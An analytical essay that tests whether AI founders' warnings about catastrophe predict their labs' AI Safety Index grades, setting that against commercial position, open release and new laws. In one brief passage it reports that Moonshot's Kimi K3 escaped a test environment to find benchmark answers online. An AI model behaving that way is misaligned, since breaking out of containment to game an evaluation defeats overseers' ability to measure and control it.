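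The correlation with Risk Assessment grades also falls to 0.24 without the three leading companies, and to 0 without those three and Mistral. If OpenAI counts as mixed, the correlation across all nine companies is 0.39. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first in this domain for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers, even though Altman now sounds less worried than Amodei.

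The Institute found no uplift trial, an important test in the same domain, for any of the flagship models it assessed from the nine companies. Founders who fear AI-assisted biological attacks have an unusually strong reason to pay for such a trial, yet the five companies with worried leaders did no better here than the other four.

### The same test seven months earlier

The December 2025 edition gives the theory much stronger support. It covered eight of the nine companies, all but Mistral, and the five with worried leaders all ranked above the other three. With the same codes, the correlation is 0.85 for all eight companies and 0.87 without the top three. Meta arguably should be coded 0 for this edition, because Yann LeCun was still its chief AI scientist when the Institute stopped collecting evidence. That change would lower the correlation for all eight to 0.78.

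The Future of Life Institute scored the bottom five companies within 0.19 points of each other, from 1.17 for xAI to 0.98 for Alibaba. Graders who weighed the evidence a little differently could easily have reversed the companies' order. By July, Meta had passed xAI and Z.ai, and Alibaba had passed xAI.

Musk kept warning about AI during those seven months, but xAI stopped answering the Institute's survey, which it had completed for the December edition, and the scandal over Grok's sexualised images broke. The relationship between stated beliefs and safety grades disappeared in that time even though most leaders kept saying the same things, so it is a poor basis for choosing an employer or writing a law.

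### What nine companies can show

Nine cases are enough to disprove some simple claims. xAI shows that a founder's warnings do not guarantee good safety practice. Meta shows that a company whose founder has a mixed record can score higher than two labs with more worried leaders. Both examples are consistent with a weaker effect, in which worry helps but other factors matter more.

The correlation could also be due to chance. There are 504 ways to distribute five 2s, three 1s and one 0 among nine companies, and 32 of them (about 6%) give a correlation at least as strong as 0.67 in either direction. A result like this would therefore be unusual but not astonishing if leaders' beliefs had nothing to do with grades. The 6% figure probably overstates the evidence for a link, because the grades were already public when the beliefs were coded, and knowing the grades can unintentionally bias the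 coding.

The result also depends heavily on single companies. Leaving out only Mistral lowers the correlation to 0.51, while leaving out only xAI raises it to 0.82. Mensch is the only clearly dismissive leader in the sample, so nobody can separate the effect of his disbelief from everything else that is unusual about Mistral. The leaders of the three leading companies all warn about AI, but those companies also have far more money and stronger models than most of the others, so the correlation can't show which of these matters.

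Adding Safe Superintelligence and Cohere, which the Index leaves out, would help fill the gaps. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence clearly deserves a 2. His company publishes so little that it might rank last, which would lower the correlation for ten companies to 0.41. If its secret work proved to be the most careful of all, the correlation would be 0.69.

Including Cohere would add a second sceptic. Aidan Gomez accepts some large-scale risks, but his dismissal of extinction risk could justify a belief score of 0. The correlation would rise to 0.76 if Cohere finished just above Mistral, but fall to 0.53 if its framework and security work put it between Meta and Z.ai.

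### The Index's verdict on leaders' words

The Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice." It bases this conclusion mainly on three companies, and much of its evidence concerns laws.

Reviewers saw a gap between the public messages of Google DeepMind's Hassabis and Google's political conduct. Google opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California safety bill that Musk supported. A trade group representing Google opposed SB 53, which later became law in California. Another opposed SB 315, an Illinois bill that includes independent audits.

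OpenAI opposed SB 1047 as well. Its co-founder Greg Brockman helped start Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $125 million and opposes what it calls burdensome regulation, including safety testing before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund any such group, and it endorsed the Illinois bill. The evidence against the company is also a little inconsistent, because reviewers criticised it for opposing SB 53, but the Institute's evidence sheet lists no public stance on that law, only a letter urging California to align its rules with federal and global ones.

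Musk personally supported SB 1047, but his company xAI took no public position on SB 53, the Illinois bill or a similar New York law. xAI did sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, whereas Meta refused to sign any of the code. Anthropic's lobbying is more consistent with its chief executive's warnings. The company endorsed SB 53 and the Illinois bill, and gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

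This evidence shows that a leader's words can be a bad guide to a company's politics, but it is weaker evidence about testing and safeguards. A company might oppose a state law because it sincerely prefers a national one, and still test its models carefully. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both lobbied against safety bills, and each got one of the best grades for Risk Assessment.

In December, the Future of Life Institute noted that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai were speaking more explicitly about existential risk, but it found no quantitative safety plans or credible systems for monitoring and controlling AI inside the companies. Cumming reports that Stuart Russell, one of the graders, asked for proof that companies could keep the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. Russell complained that they instead admit to risks as high as one in three and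 cannot justify the numbers.

The Institute's conclusion is compatible with a positive correlation between leaders' stated concern about catastrophic risk and their companies' safety grades. Companies with worried leaders may fall far short of what those leaders' warnings call for and still do somewhat better than the rest.

### Other ratings

Other researchers have rated AI companies without testing whether the companies' leaders' beliefs predict the ratings. In their review of earlier work on safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues list descriptions, ratings and critiques, but no such test. Their own scores can still be used to check whether leaders' beliefs predict ratings.

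Anthropic's framework scored 34%, OpenAI's 33%, Meta's 21%, Google DeepMind's 20%, xAI's 16% and Cohere's 8%. With Cohere coded as dismissive, the correlation between belief and score is 0.51. Without Cohere it is 0, because two of the four companies with worried leaders scored higher than Meta and two scored lower. Cohere's low score may partly reflect its decision to set aside several of the catastrophic risks that the grading covers.

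Meta's narrow lead over Google DeepMind depends on what the rating measures. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with more explicit threat scenarios and firmer wording about monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, which also covers research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Results differ on broader measures of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, scored highest. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the middle group. Mistral and xAI were in the bottom group, although their founders disagree about extinction risk more sharply than almost any other pair.

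For the eight companies that this index shares with the AI Safety Index, the correlation with the belief codes is about 0.5. But transparency about training data is weak evidence about biological-weapons tests, so the index is a poor substitute for a safety grade. Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, also reports in its summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year. Mensch was already mocking the idea of AGI before the fall, so a change in his beliefs is unlikely to explain it. The researchers had made several indicators stricter, and Mistral had stopped preparing its own report for them. Anthropic had stopped too, but it lost only 5 points, according to Wan and colleagues.

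A company's record of keeping its promises is more relevant to the question about belief. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that made eight safety and security pledges to the US government. They divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Cohere 43%.

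Those five scores are in the order the belief theory predicts. The details also offer some support, since only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every kind of danger named in the pledges, including biological weapons, hacking and AI that acts on its own. But the six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies building advanced models. Meta, a member, scored well above Cohere, although Meta's leaders were openly dismissing extreme risks at the time.

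Like the Index grades, these scores depend on what companies publish. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the pledges had changed companies' behaviour.

The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework allows a simpler comparison that includes Mistral and xAI. Among the signatories whose leaders warn of catastrophe, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI published a framework, while Z.ai did not. Among those whose leaders have mixed or dismissive views, Meta and Cohere published one and Mistral did not. The rates are four out of five for the first group and two out of three for the second, but the second group would be ahead if Mistral published a framework.

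## Commercial position, openness and law as rival explanations

The leaders of the three companies with the best grades in the AI Safety Index worry about catastrophic risk, but the companies' commercial position, their closed weights or the new laws that cover them could also explain those grades.

### What money and capability buy

Serious testing is expensive. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test what help Claude Opus 4.7 gave with known weapons. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers with those of PhD scientists, ran the model against 15 simulated computer networks, and had it look for flaws in widely used software such as browsers. xAI's published hacking results for Grok 4.1 came from two ready-made test sets, which cost far less to run.

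Labs with strong models also have more reason to test them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. A lab whose model may be near one of these thresholds needs the test result to decide what to do next, while a lab whose model is far below them expects to carry on as before whatever the result, and may prefer to spend the money on training.

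Few of the nine companies publish comparable revenue figures, so any comparison of money with grades is rough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which lead on capability, average 2.32 in the Index, and the other six average 0.75. Among those six, the labs that belong to very large companies (Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which SpaceX owns) average 0.95, and the smaller companies (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) average 0.56.

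How far a lab's models trail the leading ones predicts its safety grade better than the lab's wealth does. Money seems to help a little, but Meta accounts for much of the gap between richer and poorer labs, and Z.ai scored slightly higher than both Alibaba and xAI. xAI's grade fell after SpaceX bought it. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion but has published no tests.

### How competitors' conduct loosens the rules

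The labs that can best afford testing also compete most closely, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have safety rules that take competitors' conduct into account. In April 2025 OpenAI said that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

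The conditions have some value, because OpenAI would break its promise if it loosened its rules quietly. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and being more careful than a careless competitor is a low standard.

Google DeepMind considers competitors when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, which partly depends on what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the framework describes the added risk from Google's release as "likely low". The company may also accept its security against theft of the weights as adequate if it matches that of similar models elsewhere. Google DeepMind (2025) had already called security a collective-action problem, in which one lab's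 precautions are much less effective if other labs do not take them too.

This reasoning is dangerous when every lab uses it, even though it is sound for each lab alone. Suppose three labs have equally capable models, and the third lab's filters stop hardly any requests for malware. The first two labs can both justify loosening their filters because criminals can already use the third lab's model. Once they do, the third lab has no reason to improve its own filters, since criminals could go to the other two. Each lab is right that its own filters make little difference, but all three could have protected the public by acting together.

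Anthropic's revised promise to delay dangerous models also depends on competitors. So being among the leaders makes labs test more but makes them reluctant to promise to stop.

### Whether weaker models need less testing

Smaller labs can argue that a weaker model does less harm and so needs less testing, but a small lab that skips the tests cannot know whether this applies to its own model. Google DeepMind's framework partly supports the argument, because it treats a model that reaches none of its danger levels as an acceptable risk. However, Google DeepMind reaches that conclusion by assessing the model, and it says it may check models behind the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment.

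The argument has also become weaker as open models have improved. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its own index. The real lag may be longer, because the leading labs also have unreleased models.

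The gap seems to be wider in hacking. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3. In a simulated long attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed. The Decoder reports that in another test the leading American models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and the two Chinese models produced none. The testers still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it had been given access to the network.

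Z.ai's models are a good test of the argument because the Index gave the company an F for risk assessment. The two institutes described GLM-5.2 as the most capable open model for hacking as of June 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarised an experiment with its successor, GLM-5.3. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A model that clearly trails the leaders can therefore still do harm that a lab ought to measure before releasing it.

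The same is true of biology. The best open models are three to six months behind, so they long ago passed the general capability of the model for which Anthropic activated its biological-weapons safeguards in May 2025. They may still be worse at biology, but a lab would have to test them to find out.

The short lag also affects the leading companies' rules. If a company counts only the risk its model adds, then a few months after release it can argue that the model adds little, because an open model of similar ability is available and anyone can remove that model's safeguards.

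### What open release offers and rules out

Supporters of open weights worry about who will control AI. Mistral told Axios that a handful of companies deciding in private "what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on that risk. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds examples of people the big companies might never serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa use phones with no signal to diagnose disease in cassava leaves.

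Open weights have some safety benefits too. Researchers can study a model's internal workings and publish what they find without asking its maker for access. Defenders can use the model for work that closed models refuse, as Hugging Face did. No company or government can suddenly switch it off.

A lab that releases a model's weights can no longer recall the model or monitor its use, so it cannot, for example, notice someone working toward a weapon over several weeks. A hosted service can run a separate program that filters requests and answers, but someone running the weights on their own hardware can leave that program out.

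However, publishing weights does not stop a lab from testing first. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" threshold. An open lab can also write a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents. If openness explains poor practice, open labs should fall short mainly on safeguards after release.

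### Open and closed labs in the Index

The six closed labs have a much higher average grade than the three open ones, 1.63 compared with 0.56. The flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were closed, while those of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral were open. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models, but it counts as closed here because the Institute assessed it mainly on Qwen 3.5 Max, whose weights are private. If Alibaba counted as open, the averages would be 1.78 and 0.64.

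The three leading labs, all closed, account for most of that difference. Among the lower six, the closed labs are Meta, Alibaba and xAI, which are also the only three that belong to very large companies, so the effects of openness and money cannot be separated in that part of the Index. Closed weights also do not guarantee a good grade, since xAI scored 0.65, below Z.ai.

The domain grades give a better idea of what openness does. The table converts the letters to numbers on the Index's scale, where a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

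| Domain | Closed: Meta, Alibaba, xAI | Open: Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0.67 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.13 | 0.23 |
| Existential Safety | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 0.67 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 1.10 | 0.80 |

Open and closed labs tie in Current Harms, the domain that covers whether users can remove a model's safeguards. The open labs fall behind mostly in testing, frameworks and governance, which they could improve without closing their models. The tie does not prove that openness is harmless, because the scandal over Grok's sexualised images and Meta's record on children's safety lower the closed group's score, and standard benchmarks test open models before anyone has modified them. But the release method cannot explain why all three open labs failed Risk Assessment.

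Openness ideology could still explain it if people who believe in open release also tend to think testing is unnecessary. But the labs' behaviour suggests that most of them treat openness as a strategy. Alibaba keeps its best model private, and Meta closed its flagship and later published a model that was no longer its newest.

### Moonshot and Stability AI

Moonshot, which the Index does not cover, took a precaution because it was about to publish its model's weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

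The cut was modest. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and a determined user could try to restore the lost ability by training the model on hacking material. Moonshot made the cut because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Only the uncut version of Kimi would have outscored DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot used a comparison with other models to limit its own model's abilities, whereas Google DeepMind's clause uses one to justify accepting a risk.

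Moonshot may have had other motives. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August after escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. Whatever its motives, the company was careful about at least some dangers despite the open release.

Stability AI is a different kind of counterexample. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, became one of the best-known advocates of open models when the company released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. In 2023 he signed both the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Stability AI released the weights of its first language models a few weeks after the pause letter.

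Mostaque may have been consistent, since his company's models were much weaker than those the letter concerned. But users could switch off Stable Diffusion's filter for sexual images by changing a little code, so his concern about extinction did not produce a lasting safeguard against a more immediate harm. Outsiders also cannot infer from a lab's open weights that its founder dismisses extreme risk. Zhang Peng of Z.ai publishes his company's best models too, and he has called for a ban on superintelligence.

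### Who the laws cover

The main American laws set thresholds for both computing power and revenue. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments this year, and Illinois's SB 315 use much the same thresholds. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based.

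The EU's AI Act imposes duties on a company, whatever its revenue, when it places a general-purpose model on the European market, which can include publishing the weights. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A company with such a model must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Signing the safety chapter of the code of practice is one way to show compliance.

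| Law | What triggers the main safety duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model on the EU market, over 10²⁵ operations | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | Frameworks from January 2028 |

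Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois date. Illinois will also require annual independent audits. New York dropped a similar rule after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and New York but have 15 days in California, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

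Computing power is a crude measure of danger, because a model that falls below the legal thresholds might still be good at hacking. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times the number of parameters it uses for each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. Many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. One that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the European threshold and far below the American one.

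The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for Mistral. Its 10-megawatt cluster could hold about 5,000 modern chips, each doing perhaps 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run would reach the European threshold in a little over three weeks and the American one in nearly eight months. Large 4 is therefore more likely to fall under the European rules than the American ones.

The next table applies the tests to the labs discussed so far. The entries for smaller labs are estimates, because few of them disclose their revenue or training operations.

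| Lab | American framework duty | EU systemic-risk duties | When its frameworks appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2023 or 2024, before any of these duties began |
| Meta | Yes | Yes, though it refused to sign the code | For the Paris summit, then three months after California's law took effect |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Each version within five weeks of a summit or legal date |
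| Alibaba | Depends on training operations | Uncertain | None |
| Mistral | Probably not | Probably, for Large 4 | None |
| Cohere | Probably not | Uncertain | Last day of the Paris summit |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek | Probably not | Uncertain | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No | None |

### What the deadlines changed

The five companies with frameworks in the Index are the same five that clearly fall under California's law. But all five had published a framework, or at least a draft, before the law took effect. The Seoul deadline explains the first versions from Meta and xAI better than legislation does.

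Law seems to have had more influence on later versions, most clearly at xAI. The company timed its draft to the Paris summit and its December version to California's law. It also published its August 2025 framework 18 days after the EU's duties began, and its June 2026 version took effect about a month before the EU could start issuing fines. The August date may be a coincidence, since xAI had promised that update and was late in delivering it, but it is hard to believe that all four dates are.

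OpenAI and Anthropic responded by writing extra documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with the California law and the EU code. It says that OpenAI's older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds of computing power. Anthropic's compliance document covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the company's own policy reserves "catastrophic" for far worse events. Both companies had serious safety programmes before these laws, so the new documents are weak evidence that the laws made them more careful.

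California requires a company to set thresholds and follow its own framework but does not specify how strict the thresholds must be. Illinois's auditors will likewise check each company against its own standards. The EU code requires more, because signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, as METR (2025) points out, and that standard should rise as the best companies improve. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a business with more than $500 million in revenue, whereas the EU can fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

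California's law took effect between the Index's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, so comparing them gives an early indication of whether it improved practice. Of the five companies the law clearly covers, Meta's overall grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and the other two stayed the same. Among the three Chinese companies, no grade rose and two fell. The covered companies did slightly better, but Meta's rise may have had other causes, because it had also changed its AI leadership and released a new flagship model. Five months is a short time for a law to change practice, and the Index had added two indicators, which may also have affected the grades.

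### A lab with no product or revenue

Safe Superintelligence can avoid nearly all of these duties as long as it sells nothing. It has no model on the European market, so the EU's duties for model providers don't apply. Even if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, California won't class it as a large developer without $500 million in revenue. The billions it has raised from investors don't count as revenue, and the revenue of minority shareholders such as Nvidia probably doesn't count either, because they are unlikely to be considered affiliates.

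The lab would be only partly exempt. Any frontier developer in California, whatever its revenue, has to report critical safety incidents, must not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger, and must publish a short transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to others. But the lab would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

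That gap matters because a lab aiming for superintelligence could create its greatest danger before it has a customer. A revenue test is a sensible way to spare small businesses from paperwork, but it works poorly for a company that can raise $5 billion in a single round. Because the test depends on the previous calendar year's revenue, a company that suddenly began earning billions would not become a large developer until the following January.

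### Ranking the explanations

Commercial position explains the most about labs' safety practices, mainly because of how far each lab is behind the leading models. It fits the large gap in practices between the top three companies and the rest, and it accounts for both the leaders' expensive tests and their reluctance to promise a pause. Money alone is a weaker explanation, as xAI and Safe Superintelligence show.

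Law comes next. It explains the timing and some of the contents of recent safety documents, especially at xAI and Meta, better than commercial position does, but there is much less evidence that it has led labs to test more. Openness comes last because, although it removes important safeguards, it does not prevent the testing and planning that the open labs in the Index neglected.

The three explanations overlap so much that this order could change. Legislators made the law depend on training compute and revenue, so it mostly covers labs in a strong commercial position. Trailing labs also have a commercial reason to publish weights, since openness attracts customers who might otherwise choose a better closed model. Amazon's case may help separate the effect of money from that of openness, because Amazon is far richer than Z.ai or Mistral and published Ergo's weights on 1 December. If it tested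 Ergo for biological weapons and hacking capabilities as thoroughly as the leading labs test their closed models, lack of money would explain the missing tests at smaller labs better than openness would.

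## Whether belief shapes conduct or conduct shapes what founders say

A lab's commercial position predicts its safety practices better than its founders' warnings do. But founders help choose that position, and it gives them reasons to talk about risk in a particular way. Founders' beliefs may shape their labs' practices, or a company's interests may shape what its founder says. The practices and the statements may also both follow from the kind of company the founder wanted to build.

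### How belief could affect a release

Founders rarely test models themselves. Their fear of catastrophe can change what their labs release only if they hire people who take it seriously, fund the work, choose a legal structure that allows the expense, and let someone stop a release.

Hiring is probably the easiest way for a founder's beliefs to shape a lab's conduct, since a founder who talks about extinction attracts researchers who worry about it. Employees' convictions also seem to matter in other industries. *Red, blue, and purple firms*, a study of Fortune 500 companies, used employees' political donations to measure their ideology and found that it predicted advances in corporate social responsibility. The link seemed stronger in companies that rely heavily on skilled staff, as AI labs do. But a founder who worries about extinction may never hire a serious safety team, as seems to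 have happened at xAI. Staff may also have other priorities, as when OpenAI's employees rebelled in support of Sam Altman.

Funding safety work is harder. OpenAI, for example, did not give Ilya Sutskever's team the computing power it had promised. A safety filter loses sales immediately when it blocks harmless requests, but nobody can count the attacks it prevents. Anthropic admits in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

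A founder can choose a legal structure that protects such spending from investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests this obligation could lead some investors to value the stock less. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that, under the proposed listing, a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

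This arrangement protects the founders' judgement, whatever it is, so it fails if they change their minds. The trust is only a partial check. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

The last step is giving someone the power to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute told OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and could not determine who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. A worried chief executive could use an override to block a model the advisers had approved. But the chief executive is also under the most pressure to release when a rival is ahead.

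Sincerely worried founders could therefore run careless labs even if belief matters at every step. For example, if each of the four steps independently had an 80% chance of working (an invented figure), all four would work only 41% of the time.

### Research on chief executives

Management researchers have studied a broader version of this question. *Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) proposed that managers' backgrounds partly predict their companies' strategies and performance. *Upper echelons theory* (2007) restates the reasoning that executives interpret situations through their experience, values and personality, and act on that interpretation. Anthropic's and Cohere's opposite responses to inconclusive evidence about biological weapons may be an example.

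The theory is hard to test because a company's habits and its manager's habits look alike from outside. To separate the two, *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed managers who changed jobs. It covered about 600 large American companies and slightly over 500 managers, each of whom had spent at least three years at each of two or more companies. If two companies both borrowed more under the same manager than under other people, the researchers could attribute some of the borrowing to that manager.

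Bertrand and Schoar built statistical models that accounted for lasting differences between companies and for changes in their circumstances. Adding the managers' identities raised the share of variation the models explained by more than four percentage points on average, a moderate effect. Managers mattered most for decisions such as acquisitions, dividends and cost-cutting. The researchers acknowledged that the effect might not come from managers imposing their preferences. For example, a board that has already decided to expand may hire someone known for buying companies.

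*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) tried to remove the effect of the board's choice by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans. An early version, summarised in *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011), covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 and used deaths, health problems and some ordinary retirements. Investment, debt, growth and profitability did not change abnormally after these departures. In the published version, policies did change abnormally after other departures, and changed more when the company could probably choose from a larger pool of replacements. Managers may therefore differ, but boards seem to anticipate this and choose the manager who suits the policy they want.

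Bertrand and Schoar's statistics may also be flawed. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the analysis and got mostly weaker results. They then randomly reassigned managers in the data to companies where they had never worked. These false careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones, so much of the original effect may be an artefact of the method.

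*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) helps to reconcile these findings. The 2026 version examines 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, including 152 sudden ones. In the four days around a sudden death, the share price fell by an average of only 1%, after adjusting for the market. But it fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Operating performance also changed little on average but varied unusually widely. A study that looks only at averages can miss these effects, because those of good and bad chief executives cancel out.

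The effects also varied with company size and founder age. Share prices fell an average of 6.7% in the smallest third of companies and rose 1.6% in the largest third. They fell 5.9% after the deaths of young founders and rose 7% after those of old ones. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders may have more control or be harder to remove, which would magnify the effects of both good and bad leadership.

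### Executives' values and social responsibility

The closest parallel to founders' beliefs about AI is research on chief executives' politics. *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) measured the ideology of 249 chief executives from their political donations in the ten years before they took the job. Companies led by liberals made greater advances in social responsibility than those led by conservatives, and the difference was larger when the chief executive had more power. Liberals' support for such programmes also depended less on recent profits. The researchers described conservatives as "fair weather supporters", who back social responsibility when they think the company can afford it (Social Science Space, 2013).

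This design has two advantages over any comparison based on AI founders' interviews. A chief executive's later conduct could not have influenced donations made years earlier, and donating takes the executive's own money, while giving an interview does not. However, the design doesn't rule out the possibility that a board hired a liberal chief executive because the company already wanted to do more for society.

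Later results are mixed. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019) used 3,136 yearly observations of 751 American chief executives and again found that companies led by liberals did more. But *How the White House affects corporate social responsibility*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that left-leaning executives' social responsibility efforts fell by 18% when the president shared their politics. Their values had presumably not changed, but they may have felt that the government was now doing this work. Some studies have found that chief executives' ideology does not predict social responsibility.

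### What carries over to AI labs

Founders probably matter more at AI labs than the average chief executive does at a listed company. Most of these labs are young, several started very small, and founders control many of them. Boards did not choose Elon Musk or Ilya Sutskever to carry out an existing plan, so Fee and colleagues' explanation applies less to them. However, investors can partly fill that role by funding founders whose plans they like.

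The problem's complexity may also increase a founder's influence. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos use a theoretical model to argue that managers give their limited attention to what they already understand, so small differences in their expertise can produce very different companies in complex environments. For example, a founder who knows biology might focus on pathogens, while one who knows computer security might focus on stolen model weights.

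xAI is an awkward case for this research. If power strengthens the link between values and conduct, as Chin and colleagues found, a founder with as much control as Musk should have turned his fear into practice more fully than most. One exception cannot refute an average, but it is a reason not to assume that founder control makes a worried founder's lab safe.

None of these studies measured precautions against rare disasters. Unlike dividends or charitable programmes, such precautions may bring a company no benefit for years. The finding about fair-weather supporters suggests that if a founder's concern is sincere, the lab should maintain its safety budget in a bad year. Outsiders have had little chance to test this because the leading labs have been growing so fast.

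### Whether warnings pay

Arthur Mensch accuses rivals of using fear as marketing, which would mean that a company's interests determine what its founder says. He competes with the people he accuses, but some critics who do not sell AI agree with him. When Altman and more than 350 others signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, the linguist Emily Bender said that people in the industry were pointing at a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, such as data theft and energy use (Goudarzi, 2023).

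Warnings about AI's dangers can help a lab recruit safety researchers, win cautious customers and raise money from investors who think a technology powerful enough to be dangerous must also be valuable. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that AI's enormous risk and potential together are, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. The founders say in their letter to prospective shareholders that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

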